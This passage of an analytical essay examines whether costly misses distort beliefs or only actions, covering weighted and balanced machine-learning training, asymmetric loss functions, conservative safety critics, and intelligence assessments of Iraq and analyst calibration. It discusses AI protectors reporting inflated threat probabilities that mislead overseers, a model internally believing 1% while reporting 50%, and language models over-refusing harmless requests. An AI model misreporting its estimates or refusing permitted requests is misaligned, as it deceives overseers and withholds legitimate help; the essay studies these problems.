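With equal costs, a right guess won 3 Swiss francs and a wrong one lost 3. With unequal costs, the stakes doubled to 6 francs if the state was red, so mistaking red for blue cost twice as much as mistaking blue for red. This raised the share of red guesses from 16.9% to 58.8%.

Accurate beliefs could produce a rise of about that size. By Bayes' rule, someone who relies on the private signal should put the chance of red at 43% after a red signal and 25% after a blue one. With equal costs, the threshold for guessing red is 50%, so that person should never guess it. With unequal costs, the threshold is 33%, so they should guess red after every red signal, which is about 47% of the time. Participants guessed red more often than this under both sets of costs, but the increase of 42 percentage points is close to the 47 expected from accurate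 beliefs. The experiment recorded only guesses, so some participants may still have come to overestimate the chance of red.

The experiment used two wordings to test for a bias that participants might already have had. According to the hyperactive agency detection hypothesis, overlooking a hidden enemy was so dangerous for our ancestors that people now see unseen agents behind too many events. Four treatments therefore changed the instructions for the red state from "Your income falls by 3 CHF" to "We will punish you with a reduction of 3 CHF", and reworded the gains in the same way, without changing the amounts.

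The new wording had no detectable effect. With equal costs and hidden guesses, Efferson and colleagues estimated that it added 2.6 percentage points to the share of red guesses, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −21 to +6.5, so they could easily have missed a modest effect. They acknowledge that people may have the bias and the wording may not have triggered it. They did not preregister the study.

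### How to tell the two guards apart

The simplest way to distinguish Marta from Idris is to ask them, when nothing depends on the answer, how likely a fire is. They need to give a number, because Marta might answer yes to "Is there a fire?" just to be safe. Marta will say 1% and Idris 50%, and we can check who is right against a log of past smells and their causes.

Studies of optimism ask similar questions, such as how likely people think they are to be mugged. Jefferson points out that the answer isn't tied to any particular action, and counts this against error management as an explanation of optimism, since a false belief can benefit people only through what it leads them to do. But the lack of a linked action is an advantage when the aim is to find out what people believe.

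Some studies do suggest distorted beliefs. Haselton and Nettle describe one in which Maner and colleagues showed people frightening film clips, then asked them to read the emotions in photographs of neutral faces. The frightened viewers, most of them white, saw more anger in men's faces, especially those of Black and Arab men. The film gave them no evidence about the men in the photographs, and those men couldn't hurt them, so a low threshold for action is a poor explanation of the result.

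The evidence about courtship is harder to interpret. In a study by Abbey, hidden observers watched a man and a woman talk, and male observers rated the woman's sexual interest higher than female observers did. McKay and Efferson say that the two groups can't both be unbiased if they have the same evidence, but add that men and women may have arrived with different past experience. In later work by Haselton and Buss, men gave higher ratings overall, but men and women agreed closely about which dating behaviours signalled more interest, with correlations above 0.90. Both results are possible because a person can overestimate interest in every case and still rank the cases well.

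A bet gives the guards a reason to answer carefully. Suppose each can win £10 if there is a fire and lose £1 if there isn't. The bet is worth taking if the chance of fire is above about 9%, so Idris should accept it and Marta should refuse. If the prize were £200, both should accept, and their choices wouldn't show whether their beliefs differ.

McKay and Efferson find a similar flaw in an experiment by Wilke and Barrett, who paid people to predict a series of hits and misses. Participants tended to guess that a streak would continue. But the series was as random as coin tosses, so every way of guessing paid equally well, and someone with accurate beliefs might have guessed the same way. McKay and Efferson suggest announcing in advance that there will be exactly 50 hits and 50 misses. If the first two were hits, the chance of a third would then be 48 in 98, and anyone who kept predicting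 hits would be losing money because of a false belief.

The guards might also act differently from each other if the costs changed. Suppose both move to a hospital where patients are in surgery, and a needless evacuation is a quarter as bad as a missed fire. The threshold for evacuating is now 20%. When they smell the same faint smoke, Marta sends someone to look because she puts the chance of fire at 1%. Idris evacuates because his 50% estimate exceeds both the new threshold and his old one. This test could mislead if Marta had evacuated so often that she now did it out of habit. She would then evacuate the hospital too, even though her estimate was still 1%, so it is best to ask her for that estimate as well.

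### Whether the estimate and the action are separate

Marta first estimates how likely a fire is and then decides whether that is likely enough to act on. If her employer tells her to worry more about missed fires, she can lower her threshold for acting without changing her estimate. Idris's threshold is fixed at 50%, so he will become more cautious only if he comes to believe fires are more likely.

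Whether unequal costs distort a protector's beliefs or only its choices can depend on how engineers build it. If it estimates the probability of a threat and a separate rule decides whether to act, the 99-to-1 cost ratio can go into the rule and the probability can stay accurate. If a single number is both the threat estimate and, above a fixed cutoff, the trigger for action, training that penalizes misses more heavily can make the protector more cautious only by raising that number.

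## How training on unequal losses raises the estimates themselves

Engineers usually train a model to estimate probabilities by giving it past cases, comparing its estimates with what happened, and adjusting it to reduce a penalty called the loss. A common choice is the logarithmic loss. If the model estimates a probability p that a threat is real, the loss is −ln p when the threat is real and −ln(1 − p) when it is harmless. For a real threat, an estimate of 90% gives a loss of 0.11, while an estimate of 10% gives a loss of 2.30.

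The logarithmic loss is a proper scoring rule, meaning that stating the true probability gives the best expected score. Weighted training multiplies the loss on real threats by a weight, w. In the running example, where a missed threat is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, w is 99, and stating the true probability no longer gives the best expected score.

### How a 1% chance becomes 50%

Consider a group of cases that the model can't tell apart, and let q be the share of them that are real. If the model gives each of them probability p, its average loss is

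−wq ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p)

Raising p lowers the first term and increases the second. The total is smallest when

p = wq / (wq + 1 − q)

Without weighting, w is 1 and the best output is q. A larger w makes the reported odds w times the true odds, so training adds ln w to the log-odds of every case, however strong the evidence. At w = 99, it adds about 4.6.

Training approaches this value through many small adjustments. Each real threat in the group pushes the log-odds up in proportion to w(1 − p), and each harmless case pushes them down in proportion to p. If one case in a group of 100 is real and w is 99, the pushes balance when 99(1 − p) = 99p. The estimate therefore settles at 50%, because the one real threat has as much weight as the 99 harmless cases together.

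| True probability | Reported probability at w = 99 | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.98% | 98 times |
| 0.1% | 9% | 90 times |
| 1% | 50% | 50 times |
| 10% | 92% | 9 times |
| 50% | 99% | 2 times |

The relative error is largest for the least likely threats. The error in percentage points is largest when the true probability is about 9%, which the model estimates as 91%.

Suppose weighted training produced the AI in the running example, with a d′ of 2. Its estimates would average 22% for harmless cases and 78% for real threats. Its 10,000 estimates would sum to about 2,300, although only 100 of the cases are real threats. But if it acted whenever its estimate exceeded 50%, it would act on exactly the cases whose true probability exceeds 1%. It would raise the same 1,655 alarms as an accurate AI with a 1% threshold, so designers who looked only at the penalty points would find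 nothing wrong.

The error would matter as soon as someone used the AI's numbers as probabilities. An overseer who set the cutoff at 1%, the right threshold for accurate probabilities, would count the cost ratio twice, because training had already built it into the estimates. The AI would then act on about 8,900 of the 9,900 harmless cases.

Designers may also give worse catastrophes larger weights, such as 999 for severe threats and 9 for minor ones. The AI would then report a severe threat with a true probability of 1% as 91% likely, and a minor threat with a true probability of 50% as 90% likely. A single weight keeps threats in order of probability, but with two weights an unlikely threat can rank above a much likelier one. If someone then multiplies the reported probability by the severity, they count the severity twice.

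Caplin, Martin and Marx (2022), in *Calibrating for Class Weights by Modeling Machine Learning*, proved that the formula holds for a broad class of proper scoring rules, including squared error and the logarithmic loss. They also tested it on 112,120 chest X-rays, fewer than 2% of which were labeled "pneumonia". They trained neural networks at weights of 1 to 1, 9 to 1 and 99 to 1, averaged the outputs of 80 networks for each image, and sorted the images into ten groups by score. At equal weights, the scores matched the actual share of pneumonia in each group. At the two unequal weights, they were too high, by close to the amount the formula predicts. The averaging probably helped, as Caplin and colleagues acknowledge, because neural networks can be overconfident for other reasons. A single network might follow the formula less closely.

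Caplin and colleagues describe the algorithm as if it formed an accurate belief and then reported an inflated score to reduce its loss. This description is a mathematical device, since an ordinary X-ray network has no second output that gives a separate, accurate estimate. Taken literally, it would make the algorithm dishonest, because the algorithm would believe 1% and report 50%. A larger AI might have a separate internal estimate, and if weighted training left that estimate at 1% but trained the AI to say 50%, its overestimate wouldn't be honest.

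### Balancing the training data has the same effect

A protector can learn to overestimate threats when engineers balance its training data, even if nobody has decided that misses are worse. If real threats make up 1% of the training cases, a model that calls everything harmless is right 99% of the time. Engineers often try to prevent a model from learning to do this by copying the threat cases, discarding most of the harmless ones, or generating artificial threats.

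If 1 case in 100 is a real threat, including each real threat 99 times in the training data makes half of the cases real threats. The total loss is the same as with a weight of 99, so the model learns the same inflated probabilities. Its estimates are accurate for the training data, but real threats are far rarer where the model will be used.

Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026), in *Tipping the Balance*, tested this practice on ten medical datasets covering 605,842 patients. The tasks included predicting deaths in intensive care and finding undiagnosed diabetes. For each task, they trained some models on the original data and others on data balanced 1 to 1, then compared them on data kept out of training.

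Balancing hardly changed how well the models ranked patients. The chance that a model gave a random patient with the condition a higher risk than a random patient without it typically fell by one percentage point or less. But the probabilities themselves got worse. The Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, typically rose by 0.029 to 0.080, depending on the method of balancing. In the diabetes data, where 4% of people had the disease, discarding healthy cases raised one model's Brier score from 0.027 to 0.184. Giving everyone a 4% risk would have scored about 0.04.

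These results also allow a rough check of the formula. Balancing a dataset in which 4% of people are ill is equivalent to a weight of 24, which should add 3.2 to the log-odds. Andersen and colleagues report each model's error on that scale, and the same diabetes model's error grew by 3.2. When they discarded common cases, at least one model's shift was within 0.1 of the predicted amount in six of the ten datasets.

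The other four datasets fit less well, and in two of them the original model was already badly miscalibrated. Copying rare cases sometimes produced a much smaller shift than the formula predicts, perhaps because a flexible model can memorize the copies. Andersen and colleagues tested only 1-to-1 balancing and suggest that a milder ratio might distort the probabilities less. This is consistent with the formula, in which a smaller weight adds less to the log-odds.

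### When ignorance raises the severity estimate

Unequal losses can also inflate estimates of severity. Suppose an AI forecasts the damage from a cyberattack, and its designers penalize it 99 points for every billion dollars by which it guesses too low and one point for every billion by which it guesses too high. Statisticians call this a quantile loss. Raising the forecast slightly reduces the penalty by 99 points per billion if the damage turns out to be higher, and increases it by one point per billion if the damage turns out to be lower. The AI therefore minimizes its expected penalty by raising its forecast until there is only a 1% chance that the damage will exceed it. That forecast is the 99th percentile, a worst-case estimate from the pessimistic end of what the evidence allows.

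The more uncertain the AI is, the further the 99th percentile lies above the mean. Suppose the AI is assessing two attacks, and its beliefs about the damage from each form a bell curve with a mean of $10 billion. If the standard deviation is $2 billion for the first attack and $6 billion for the second, it reports $14.7 billion for the first and $24 billion for the second. The second estimate is more than $9 billion higher only because the AI knows less about that attack.

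The LINEX loss, which the econometrician Arnold Zellner studied in 1986, can make the estimate rise even faster with uncertainty. Its formula is

loss = exp(ae) − ae − 1

where e is the actual damage minus the forecast. If a is positive, the loss grows roughly exponentially for underestimates and roughly in a straight line for overestimates. When the beliefs form a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the best forecast is

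mean + aσ²/2

With a = 0.5, the AI would report $11 billion for the better-understood attack and $19 billion for the other. Tripling the standard deviation triples the amount added to the mean under the quantile loss, but multiplies it by nine under LINEX.

Christoffersen and Diebold (1997), in *Optimal Prediction Under Asymmetric Loss*, showed more generally that unequal losses bias the best forecast and that the right amount of bias usually changes over time. The best forecast can depend on how volatile the quantity currently is as well as on its average. A protector's forecast of deaths from a new epidemic could therefore start high and fall as data reduced the uncertainty, even if the expected toll stayed the same.

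Catastrophes often have a small chance of being enormous, which a bell curve doesn't capture well. Suppose an attack has a 99.5% chance of doing $5 billion of damage and a 0.5% chance of doing $1,005 billion. The mean is again $10 billion. The 99th percentile is only $5 billion, because the larger loss is too unlikely to affect it. LINEX with the same a of 0.5 gives about $994 billion, nearly as much as if the larger loss were certain. Designers who ask for a cautious estimate could therefore get half the expected damage or almost 100 times the expected damage, depending on which loss function they choose.

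### Whether weighting at least improves decisions

Inflated estimates might be acceptable if weighted training made a model better at catching the threats that matter most. *Misaligned by Design* (Autor, Caplin and colleagues, 2025) compared weighted training with ex post weighting, which trains a model to give accurate probabilities and applies the cost ratio afterwards.

They used 91,324 chest X-rays with one label each, along with CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, standard collections of small photographs in 10 and 100 categories. In the main experiments, one category counted 99 times as much as any other. They trained the models five times by each method. For ex post weighting, they applied the weighting formula to the unweighted models' probabilities. They then measured the weighted loss on separate test images. This measure should have favoured weighted training, which minimizes weighted loss.

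The table gives averages over the five runs. The last column shows the change in the final decisions' score, where correct answers in the emphasized category counted 99 times as much as other correct answers.

| Emphasized category | Loss, weighted training | Loss, ex post weighting | Reduction in loss | Improvement in decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.805 | 0.749 | 7.0% | 5.8% |
| Collapsed lung | 0.370 | 0.347 | 6.2% | 2.3% |
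| Enlarged heart | 0.401 | 0.383 | 4.5% | 0% |
| Lung infiltration | 0.214 | 0.211 | 1.4% | 0% |
| Cats (CIFAR-10) | 0.033 | 0.024 | 27.3% | 0.1% |
| Maple trees (CIFAR-100) | 0.188 | 0.159 | 15.4% | 0.9% |

Ex post weighting had the lower average loss in every case. Except for lung infiltration, its worst run also had a lower loss than the best run of weighted training. The decisions improved much less, and for two of the lung and heart conditions they didn't improve at all. The 27% reduction in loss for cats is large partly because the loss was already small, and the decision score for cats rose only from 0.988 to 0.989. Autor and colleagues also took each run's best result on the test images, which makes both methods look better than they are.

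Designers still have to account for the cost ratio. When Autor and colleagues left the probabilities from the unweighted pneumonia models unadjusted, those models did worse than the weighted ones on the weighted measures. In these experiments, the ratio helped more when it was applied after training than during it.

Their explanation is that a loss determines both the best output given what the model has learned and how much the model's score improves if it learns more. Weighting can make the output correct for what the model has learned while reducing how much its score improves with further learning. With 99-to-1 weighting, the best output is 96% when the true probability is 20%, and 99.7% when it is 80%, so learning to tell those cases apart hardly changes the output.

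Suppose a model gives a group of cases an accurate probability of 50%, and a closer reading of the images would split the group into two halves, at 20% and 80%. The split reduces the average loss by 0.096 when the weights are equal and sum to 1, but by only 0.004 when they are 0.99 and 0.01. Engineers couldn't fix this by making both weights larger, because they would normally have to make each training adjustment smaller to compensate.

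This explanation is less convincing for rare threats. If the group starts at 1% and splits into halves at 0.2% and 1.8%, the gain is 0.0019 with equal weights and 0.0020 with unequal ones. Autor and colleagues acknowledge that weighting can increase the incentive to learn when probabilities are extreme. Most cases a protector sees would have very low probabilities, so its learning might not suffer as they describe. But pneumonia appeared in only 0.3% of their training images, and ex post weighting still did better, so rarity alone doesn't make weighted training the better method.

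The number of categories may matter more. Autor and colleagues note that when three of them earlier studied only whether an X-ray showed pneumonia, they found effects that were statistically significant but small in practice. They suspect that the problem grows as tasks become more complex. A protector that sorts cases into threats and non-threats might therefore learn almost as well with weighted training as without it. Its probabilities would still be inflated, because the formula applies to whatever the model has learned.

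With more than two categories, raising one probability also lowers the others. Suppose a blackout has a 2% chance of being an attack, 49% of being a software fault and 49% of being storm damage. If attacks carry a weight of 99, the best output is 67% for an attack and about 17% for each other cause. The protector would then understate the ordinary explanations as well as overstate the attack, so an overseer who asked it what else might have caused the blackout would get a misleading answer.

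### Models trained to overestimate failure

Designers sometimes want the overestimate. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error, and a robot that learns to walk this way may break itself before it succeeds. Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, dealt with this by deliberately training a second model, the critic, to overestimate the probability that an action would lead to a catastrophic failure such as a fall.

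The critic learns partly from a record of the robot's past actions and whether they ended in failure. Bharadhwaj and colleagues added a term to the critic's loss that raises the estimates for actions the robot currently tends to choose and lowers them for actions in the record. If the robot keeps doing what it did before, the two effects largely cancel. If it starts to favour unfamiliar actions, the lack of evidence about them leads to higher estimates, as it did with the severity forecasts.

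The robot's program rejects any proposed action whose estimated risk exceeds a limit and draws another, up to 100 times. If no action passes, the robot takes the one with the lowest estimate. Bharadhwaj and colleagues proved that, with high probability, the robot's chance of failure stays below a bound after each round of learning, and that the more the critic overestimates risk, the lower this bound is.

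In five simulated tasks, including steering a car around traps, pushing a block without toppling it, and making a four-legged robot walk, the method reduced the rate of catastrophic failures by up to 50% compared with earlier methods of safe exploration. The robots did their tasks about as well or better, though stricter limits on risk slowed their learning. Aiming for an overestimate doesn't ensure that every estimate is too high. Some failures occurred even with the permitted failure rate set to zero, mainly because the critic was still inaccurate early in training.

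Bharadhwaj and colleagues could accept the bias because a high estimate only takes options away from the robot. If the critic wrongly rates a safe step as dangerous, the robot tries another and loses a little time. But the same bias would give more options to a protector that is allowed greater impact when its estimates are higher. The critic's designers know that its estimates are too high, but someone who reused it in another system might take them for ordinary probabilities.

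### Why a refusal is not an estimate

Developers train language models to refuse dangerous requests, but the models sometimes refuse harmless ones too, such as a novelist's question about how a poison works. Anyone who sees many of these false alarms may conclude that the model overestimates danger.

But a refusal is an action. Like the two guards' evacuations, it can come from a low threshold for acting or a high estimate of the threat. A model might also have learned to refuse whenever the word "poison" appears, without estimating the threat at all.

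To find out, a tester could ask the model what share of the people who send each kind of question intend harm, before and after the developers increased the penalty for harmful answers. If the model refused more often afterwards but gave the same shares, the training would have changed its threshold or taught it a cruder rule. If the shares rose with no new evidence about the people asking, the training would have raised its estimates, as weighted training did with the X-ray networks.

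## Worst-case bias among intelligence analysts

The people who judge intelligence analysts' work do something similar to training them with a weighted loss. Tetlock and Mellers (2014) observe in *Judging political judgment* that analysts usually get more blame for underpredicting a big event than for overpredicting one. For example, an analyst who failed to predict World War III would get little credit for being right about everything else.

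This kind of pressure might cause worst-case bias. An analyst notes a pessimistic possibility and labels it as such. Later reports repeat it without the caveat, and eventually other analysts treat it as the best estimate. Everyone involved may be reporting what they believe. Noting the possibility may have been useful, because a general deciding how many gas masks to pack needs to know the worst that the evidence allows. But the same worst case is misleading when someone uses it to judge whether a foreign government is lying about its weapons.

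Something like this seems to have happened in Britain's assessments of Iraq. The Joint Intelligence Committee (JIC), made up of the heads of Britain's intelligence agencies and senior officials from other departments, agrees on assessments for ministers. Its assessments had led people to expect stocks of chemical and biological weapons in Iraq, but coalition forces did not find them after entering the country in 2003. The government then asked Lord Butler and four colleagues to find out what had gone wrong. Their report, the Committee of Privy Counsellors' *Review of Intelligence on Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2004), usually called the Butler Review, compared JIC assessments going back to 1990 with the intelligence behind them.

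### Seven hundred missiles and 10,000 tonnes

In September 1990, with a war over Kuwait likely, the JIC estimated that Iraq had about 700 ballistic missiles. This was in effect a worst-case estimate, although the JIC didn't say so. Iraq fired somewhat fewer than 100 missiles in the war, and in April 1991 the JIC concluded that Iraq might have up to 600 left, "but probably less". Three weeks later the JIC said it was confident that Iraq had substantially under-reported its missiles.

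Both 1991 assessments were labelled worst-case, but the label doesn't seem to have helped much. If 600 is the most that Iraq could have, an honest declaration would almost certainly be lower, so a lower declaration is poor evidence of lying. Butler and his colleagues describe comparing declarations with worst-case estimates as a risk, but don't claim to have proved that it misled anyone. The JIC may have had other grounds for its confidence. The missile estimate also fell, and by January 1992 the JIC thought that only around 100 Scuds remained hidden.

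Just before the Gulf War, the JIC told military commanders that Iraq might have 6,000 to 10,000 tonnes of chemical agent. Analysts had worked out that Iraq's plants could produce 3,000 to 5,000 tonnes a year, then assumed that the plants had run at full capacity for the two years since the war with Iran. They stated these assumptions at the time, but after May 1991 the JIC's assessments no longer explained that the figures were worst-case.

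Iraq later told UN inspectors that it had made 3,859 tonnes of agent over the life of the programme. It said it had put 3,315 tonnes into weapons and used about 80% of that during the war with Iran. The inspectors couldn't fully verify these figures. If the figures are right, at most about 1,200 tonnes were left. An analyst who had forgotten the assumptions and took 6,000 tonnes as the minimum would have concluded that Iraq was hiding at least 4,800 tonnes.

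Butler and his colleagues defend the decision to plan for the worst, writing that it would have been "irresponsible in the highest degree" to send troops into battle on the assumption that Iraq had no chemical or biological weapons. The smoke-detector principle justified protecting the troops even if a chemical attack was unlikely, but it gave nobody a reason to believe the figure of 10,000 tonnes. Of everything in the Iraq record, this episode comes closest to showing an estimate inflated because underestimating the threat was more dangerous than overestimating it. The JIC used a cautious figure because too low a figure could have led to soldiers' deaths, and later assessments omitted that explanation.

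### What changed after Hussein Kamil defected

The JIC became less worried over the next few years. In September 1994 it thought Iraq had little need to hide chemical or biological stockpiles, because it could make new weapons quickly.

In August 1995 Hussein Kamil, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, defected. He said that Iraq had no chemical stockpiles left and had destroyed all its Scuds. The JIC repeated his claim in its assessment that month and called a significant covert stockpile of chemical weapons unlikely, its lowest estimate of the period. But after Kamil defected, Iraq admitted to an extensive biological weapons programme and to a crash programme, begun in August 1990 and later abandoned, to build a nuclear weapon within a year. These admissions gave the JIC reason to distrust Iraq, despite Kamil's reassuring testimony. The table shows how the JIC's wording changed.

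| JIC assessment | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| September 1994 | Iraq may have a secret stockpile but probably doesn't need one | Iraq has little need for hidden stockpiles |
| June 1996 | Iraq has probably not accounted for everything | Iraq may be hiding substantial parts of its programme |
| September 1998 | Some agent and munitions remain hidden | Iraq probably retains some agent, and even weapons |
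| May 2001 | Iraq retains some agent and weapons | Iraq retains the means to produce agent |

Butler and his colleagues found no reliable new intelligence to explain the change on biological weapons, so they asked officials the reason for it. The officials cited Kamil's defection, a total lack of Iraqi cooperation, and the inspectors' failure to reconcile Iraq's figures for what it had made and destroyed. Iraq had also failed to account for some growth media, the nutrients used to grow bacteria.

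Some increase in suspicion was reasonable, because a government that has concealed one weapons programme is more likely to be concealing another. An analyst who followed Bayes' rule would also have raised the estimate, by an amount that depends on how often a government that had destroyed its weapons would leave the same gaps in its records. Iraq might have destroyed stocks without documenting it, or lost the documents. According to the Butler Review, the JIC considered alternative explanations less thoroughly for chemical and biological weapons than for nuclear ones.

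The JIC also shortened its estimate of how long Iraq would need to produce biological agent, from months in 1997 to weeks in January 1999 and days in February 2002. The last reduction rested partly on reports, passed on by a foreign intelligence service, that Iraq had built mobile laboratories. Britain's Secret Intelligence Service had no direct access to the main source until well after the war. It then learned that the reports had got an important technical detail wrong. The laboratories the source described would have made a slurry unsuitable for stockpiling.

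Several of the service's own sources also proved unreliable or doubtful. The two main sources whose reports held up best had been less alarming than the others. Even an unbiased analyst would have reached some false conclusions from such material, so the size of the JIC's error doesn't measure its bias. Bias may still have affected which reports analysts believed. The Butler Review found that untried agents were given more credence than usual because sources were scarce and intelligence was urgently needed.

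### Why the nuclear assessments were better

Butler and his colleagues were impressed by the JIC's assessments of Iraq's nuclear programme, which they found thorough and balanced, with past mistakes openly corrected. In its chemical and biological assessments, the JIC was more inclined towards the worst case and applied a different burden of proof to Iraq's declarations.

The JIC had underestimated the nuclear programme too. In September 1990 it judged that Iraq, without significant outside help, would need at least three years before it could produce the uranium or plutonium for a bomb. In 1991 inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency found that Iraq had been trying several methods of enriching uranium, only one of which the JIC had considered. They also found a large collection of documents about the weapons programme. The JIC concluded that without the war Iraq could have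 had a bomb by 1993. Missing a nuclear weapon would presumably also have done more harm than missing a stock of mustard gas. If a past underestimate and the serious harm a miss could do were enough to cause worst-case bias, the nuclear assessments should have shown it as well.

The quality of the evidence may explain the difference. Chemical and biological weapons programmes can use much the same equipment and materials as civilian industry, so the signs of a weapons programme often fit a pesticide plant as well. In the severity forecasts described earlier, the AI's estimate rose with its uncertainty when it was penalized more for guessing too low. The JIC may have responded to uncertainty in a similar way. But the comparison covers only one country and one committee, so it can't confirm this. Iraq had used chemical weapons before, which would have made analysts readier to believe it had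 a chemical arsenal even if missing a threat were no worse than raising a false alarm.

The burden of proof may have been more damaging. It is a rule for deciding what to do when the evidence is inconclusive. UN inspectors could reasonably insist that Iraq prove it had destroyed its weapons, and recommend keeping up the pressure until it did. But an analyst who uses the same rule to estimate whether the weapons exist will count every weapon Iraq can't prove it destroyed as one it still has. Caution that belongs in the decision then also raises the analyst's estimate of the threat.

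Butler and his colleagues also found that past underestimates had a more lasting effect on the JIC than past overestimates, although both deserved attention. They say it is well known in intelligence work that remembering a failure can lead analysts to overestimate the next time. Disagreement was harder for readers to see because JIC assessments give a single agreed position and, unlike American ones, record no dissents.

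### Whether politics played a part

The Butler Review found no evidence of deliberate distortion or culpable negligence in the Joint Intelligence Committee's handling of intelligence. It also found no sign that officials had slanted the assessments to suit their departments' policies.

The timing supports this, since the JIC's language about chemical and biological weapons hardened between 1996 and 1998, several years before the government decided in 2002 to go beyond containing Iraq. People outside the British government shared the suspicion. Hans Blix, who led the UN inspectors before the war, later wrote that his gut feeling was that Iraq still had prohibited weapons. He kept that feeling to himself and gained nothing from it, so it probably wasn't strategic.

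Other evidence is less favourable to the government. In March 2002 officials told ministers that the intelligence was too weak to prove a large-scale breach of Iraq's obligations. That September the government published a dossier on Iraq's weapons under the JIC's name, leaving out warnings that some of the judgments rested on little intelligence. Tony Blair told Parliament that the intelligence was "extensive, detailed and authoritative". The dossier also contained the claim that Iraq could deploy some chemical and biological weapons within 45 minutes. Analysts had judged that this referred to short-range battlefield weapons, but neither the JIC's own assessment nor the dossier included that judgment.

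Salon's *The devil's in the detail* (2004) argues that the body of the Butler Review showed a wider gap between Blair's conclusions and the intelligence than an earlier inquiry had revealed. The Carnegie Endowment (2004) similarly accuses US administration officials of misrepresenting the threat far beyond the errors in the intelligence, by dropping the caveats and probabilities in public. It also quotes a critic who described the alarming statements of Dick Cheney, Condoleezza Rice and others as pressure.

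These accusations mostly concern what politicians told the public. Ministers had seen JIC warnings that the public had not. A minister who left those warnings out to win support for a policy would be guilty of something close to strategic inflation, even if every analyst had been honest. Politics could have influenced the analysts too. Butler and his colleagues acknowledge that producing the dossier strained the JIC's neutrality, and an analyst who knows what the prime minister hopes to hear may lean that way without any instruction that an inquiry could find. Honest overestimation seems the better explanation for the assessments of the 1990s, but the evidence for the autumn of 2002 is more mixed.

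### 63,130 judgments by national security officials

Iraq is only one case, but *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) examines whether officials misjudge probabilities in general, using 63,130 judgments from 1,894 military and civilian officials. The officials came from more than 40 NATO allies and partners and were studying at four institutions, including the NATO Defense College and the US National War College. Between 2015 and 2023, each took a survey of 30 to 40 questions on military, economic and political affairs. One question was how likely it was that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined.

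The officials were far too confident. Statements that they considered 90% likely were true only about 57% of the time (58% in Friedman's summary). When they were completely certain that a statement was true or false, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. Their average Brier score was 0.280, worse than the 0.250 they would have earned by answering 50% to every question. Moving every answer closer to 50% would have improved the scores of 96% of them.

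The officials knew quite a lot and could generally tell which statements were more likely to be true, but their overconfidence cancelled out the benefit. They were no less overconfident in forecasts than in questions about current facts, and they remained overconfident when they expressed their confidence in words. Statements they called "almost certain" were false 32% of the time.

Overconfidence can also lead people to underestimate danger, because it makes them too sure that things won't happen. Statements that the officials gave a 10% chance of being true were true 32% of the time. If those statements had all described threats, the officials would have underestimated the danger by a factor of about three.

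The officials' errors were larger at the 90% mark (33 percentage points) than at the 10% mark (22 points), which suggests they were too ready to believe false statements. The wording of the questions could have caused this, so Friedman tested that possibility. He asked some officials for the chances that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and others for the chances that ISIS had killed more than Boko Haram. The two average answers should add up to 100%, or slightly less if a tie is possible. Across 280 such pairs of questions, the sum averaged 110% and exceeded 100% in 244 of them.

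### A lean towards "true" is not a lean towards danger

On average, the officials overestimated the chance that a statement was true by about five percentage points, whether Friedman gave them the statement or its opposite. This is good evidence that they were biased towards answering "true", but it can't show that they were biased towards seeing danger.

Suppose a hostile state has a 20% chance of testing a missile this year. The table shows how officials with different biases would answer the two versions of the question.

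| Official's bias | "It will test a missile" | "It will not test a missile" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 80% | 100% |
| Towards "true", by 5 points | 25% | 85% | 110% |
| Towards danger, by 10 points | 30% | 70% | 100% |
| Both | 35% | 75% | 110% |

An official who consistently exaggerates danger overstates the chance of a test and understates the chance of no test by the same amount, so the two estimates still add up to 100%. Friedman's experiment was designed to detect a different bias, and his article doesn't compare threatening statements with harmless ones. In many of his questions, neither answer is more threatening than the other. The officials also faced no consequences for missing a threat, since they were only taking a survey.

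Friedman also gave one of the surveys to 775 people recruited online. They were about as overconfident as the officials, although nobody would ever blame them for missing an attack. Overconfidence, at least, doesn't seem to require a job in which misses are costly. (It also shrank after a two-minute briefing.)

A lean towards "true" could still make a protector overestimate threats, because people usually ask analysts about dangers. Friedman gives the example of aluminium tubes Iraq was importing in 2002. American analysts concluded that the tubes were for enriching uranium, but they turned out to be for conventional rockets. The lean makes a nuclear programme seem likelier when analysts are asked only whether the tubes are for one, but it favours the harmless explanation when they are asked about rockets instead. This could happen even if officials didn't fear misses more than false alarms,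 though a lean of five points would account for only a small part of a serious overestimate.

### Analysts who were not confident enough

Not all evidence about analysts shows overconfidence. Mandel and Barnes (2014) examined 1,514 forecasts by the Middle East division of the Canadian Intelligence Secretariat. By Friedman's account, the analysts were systematically underconfident, assigning probabilities too close to 50%.

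Unlike Friedman's officials, these analysts were making real forecasts as part of their jobs and were accountable for them. Tetlock and Mellers point out that 96% of the forecasts looked less than a year ahead, and suspect that many were easy. More than half got a nearly perfect score, with a probability of 0% or 10% for something that didn't happen, or 90% or 100% for something that did. In *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence*, Mandel and Tetlock (2018) suggest that training may also push analysts towards underconfidence, because it warns them about overconfidence and barely covers the opposite error.

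Underconfidence is compatible with worst-case bias, because an underconfident analyst can easily overestimate rare threats. If a threat has a 2% chance of being real and the analyst cautiously says 10%, the estimate is both too close to 50% and five times too high. The same caution would make the analyst underestimate a threat that was nearly certain. Most of the threats a protector sees are improbable, so an underconfident protector would usually report too much danger.

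The other two studies Friedman describes are smaller. Miller analysed 199 judgments about nuclear proliferation in US National Intelligence Estimates. The judgments were quite overconfident at first and improved over time. Stastny and Lehner studied 99 forecasts by US analysts and found overconfidence on some subjects, underconfidence on others and poor calibration overall.

Friedman's summaries of these three studies report how confident the analysts were but don't compare threatening outcomes with harmless ones. An overconfident analyst may be too sure of peace or too sure of war. Miller's judgments all concerned a threat, but an overconfident analyst could still have been too certain that a country would build a bomb or too certain that it wouldn't. So neither the Canadian nor the American results can confirm or refute a general tendency to overestimate danger.

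### How to separate the possible causes

Friedman suggests two explanations for the lean towards "true". One is availability, the tendency to judge an event more likely when it comes to mind more easily. People may find it easier to picture how a statement could be true than how it could be false. The other is agreement bias, the tendency to agree with whatever statement someone puts forward.

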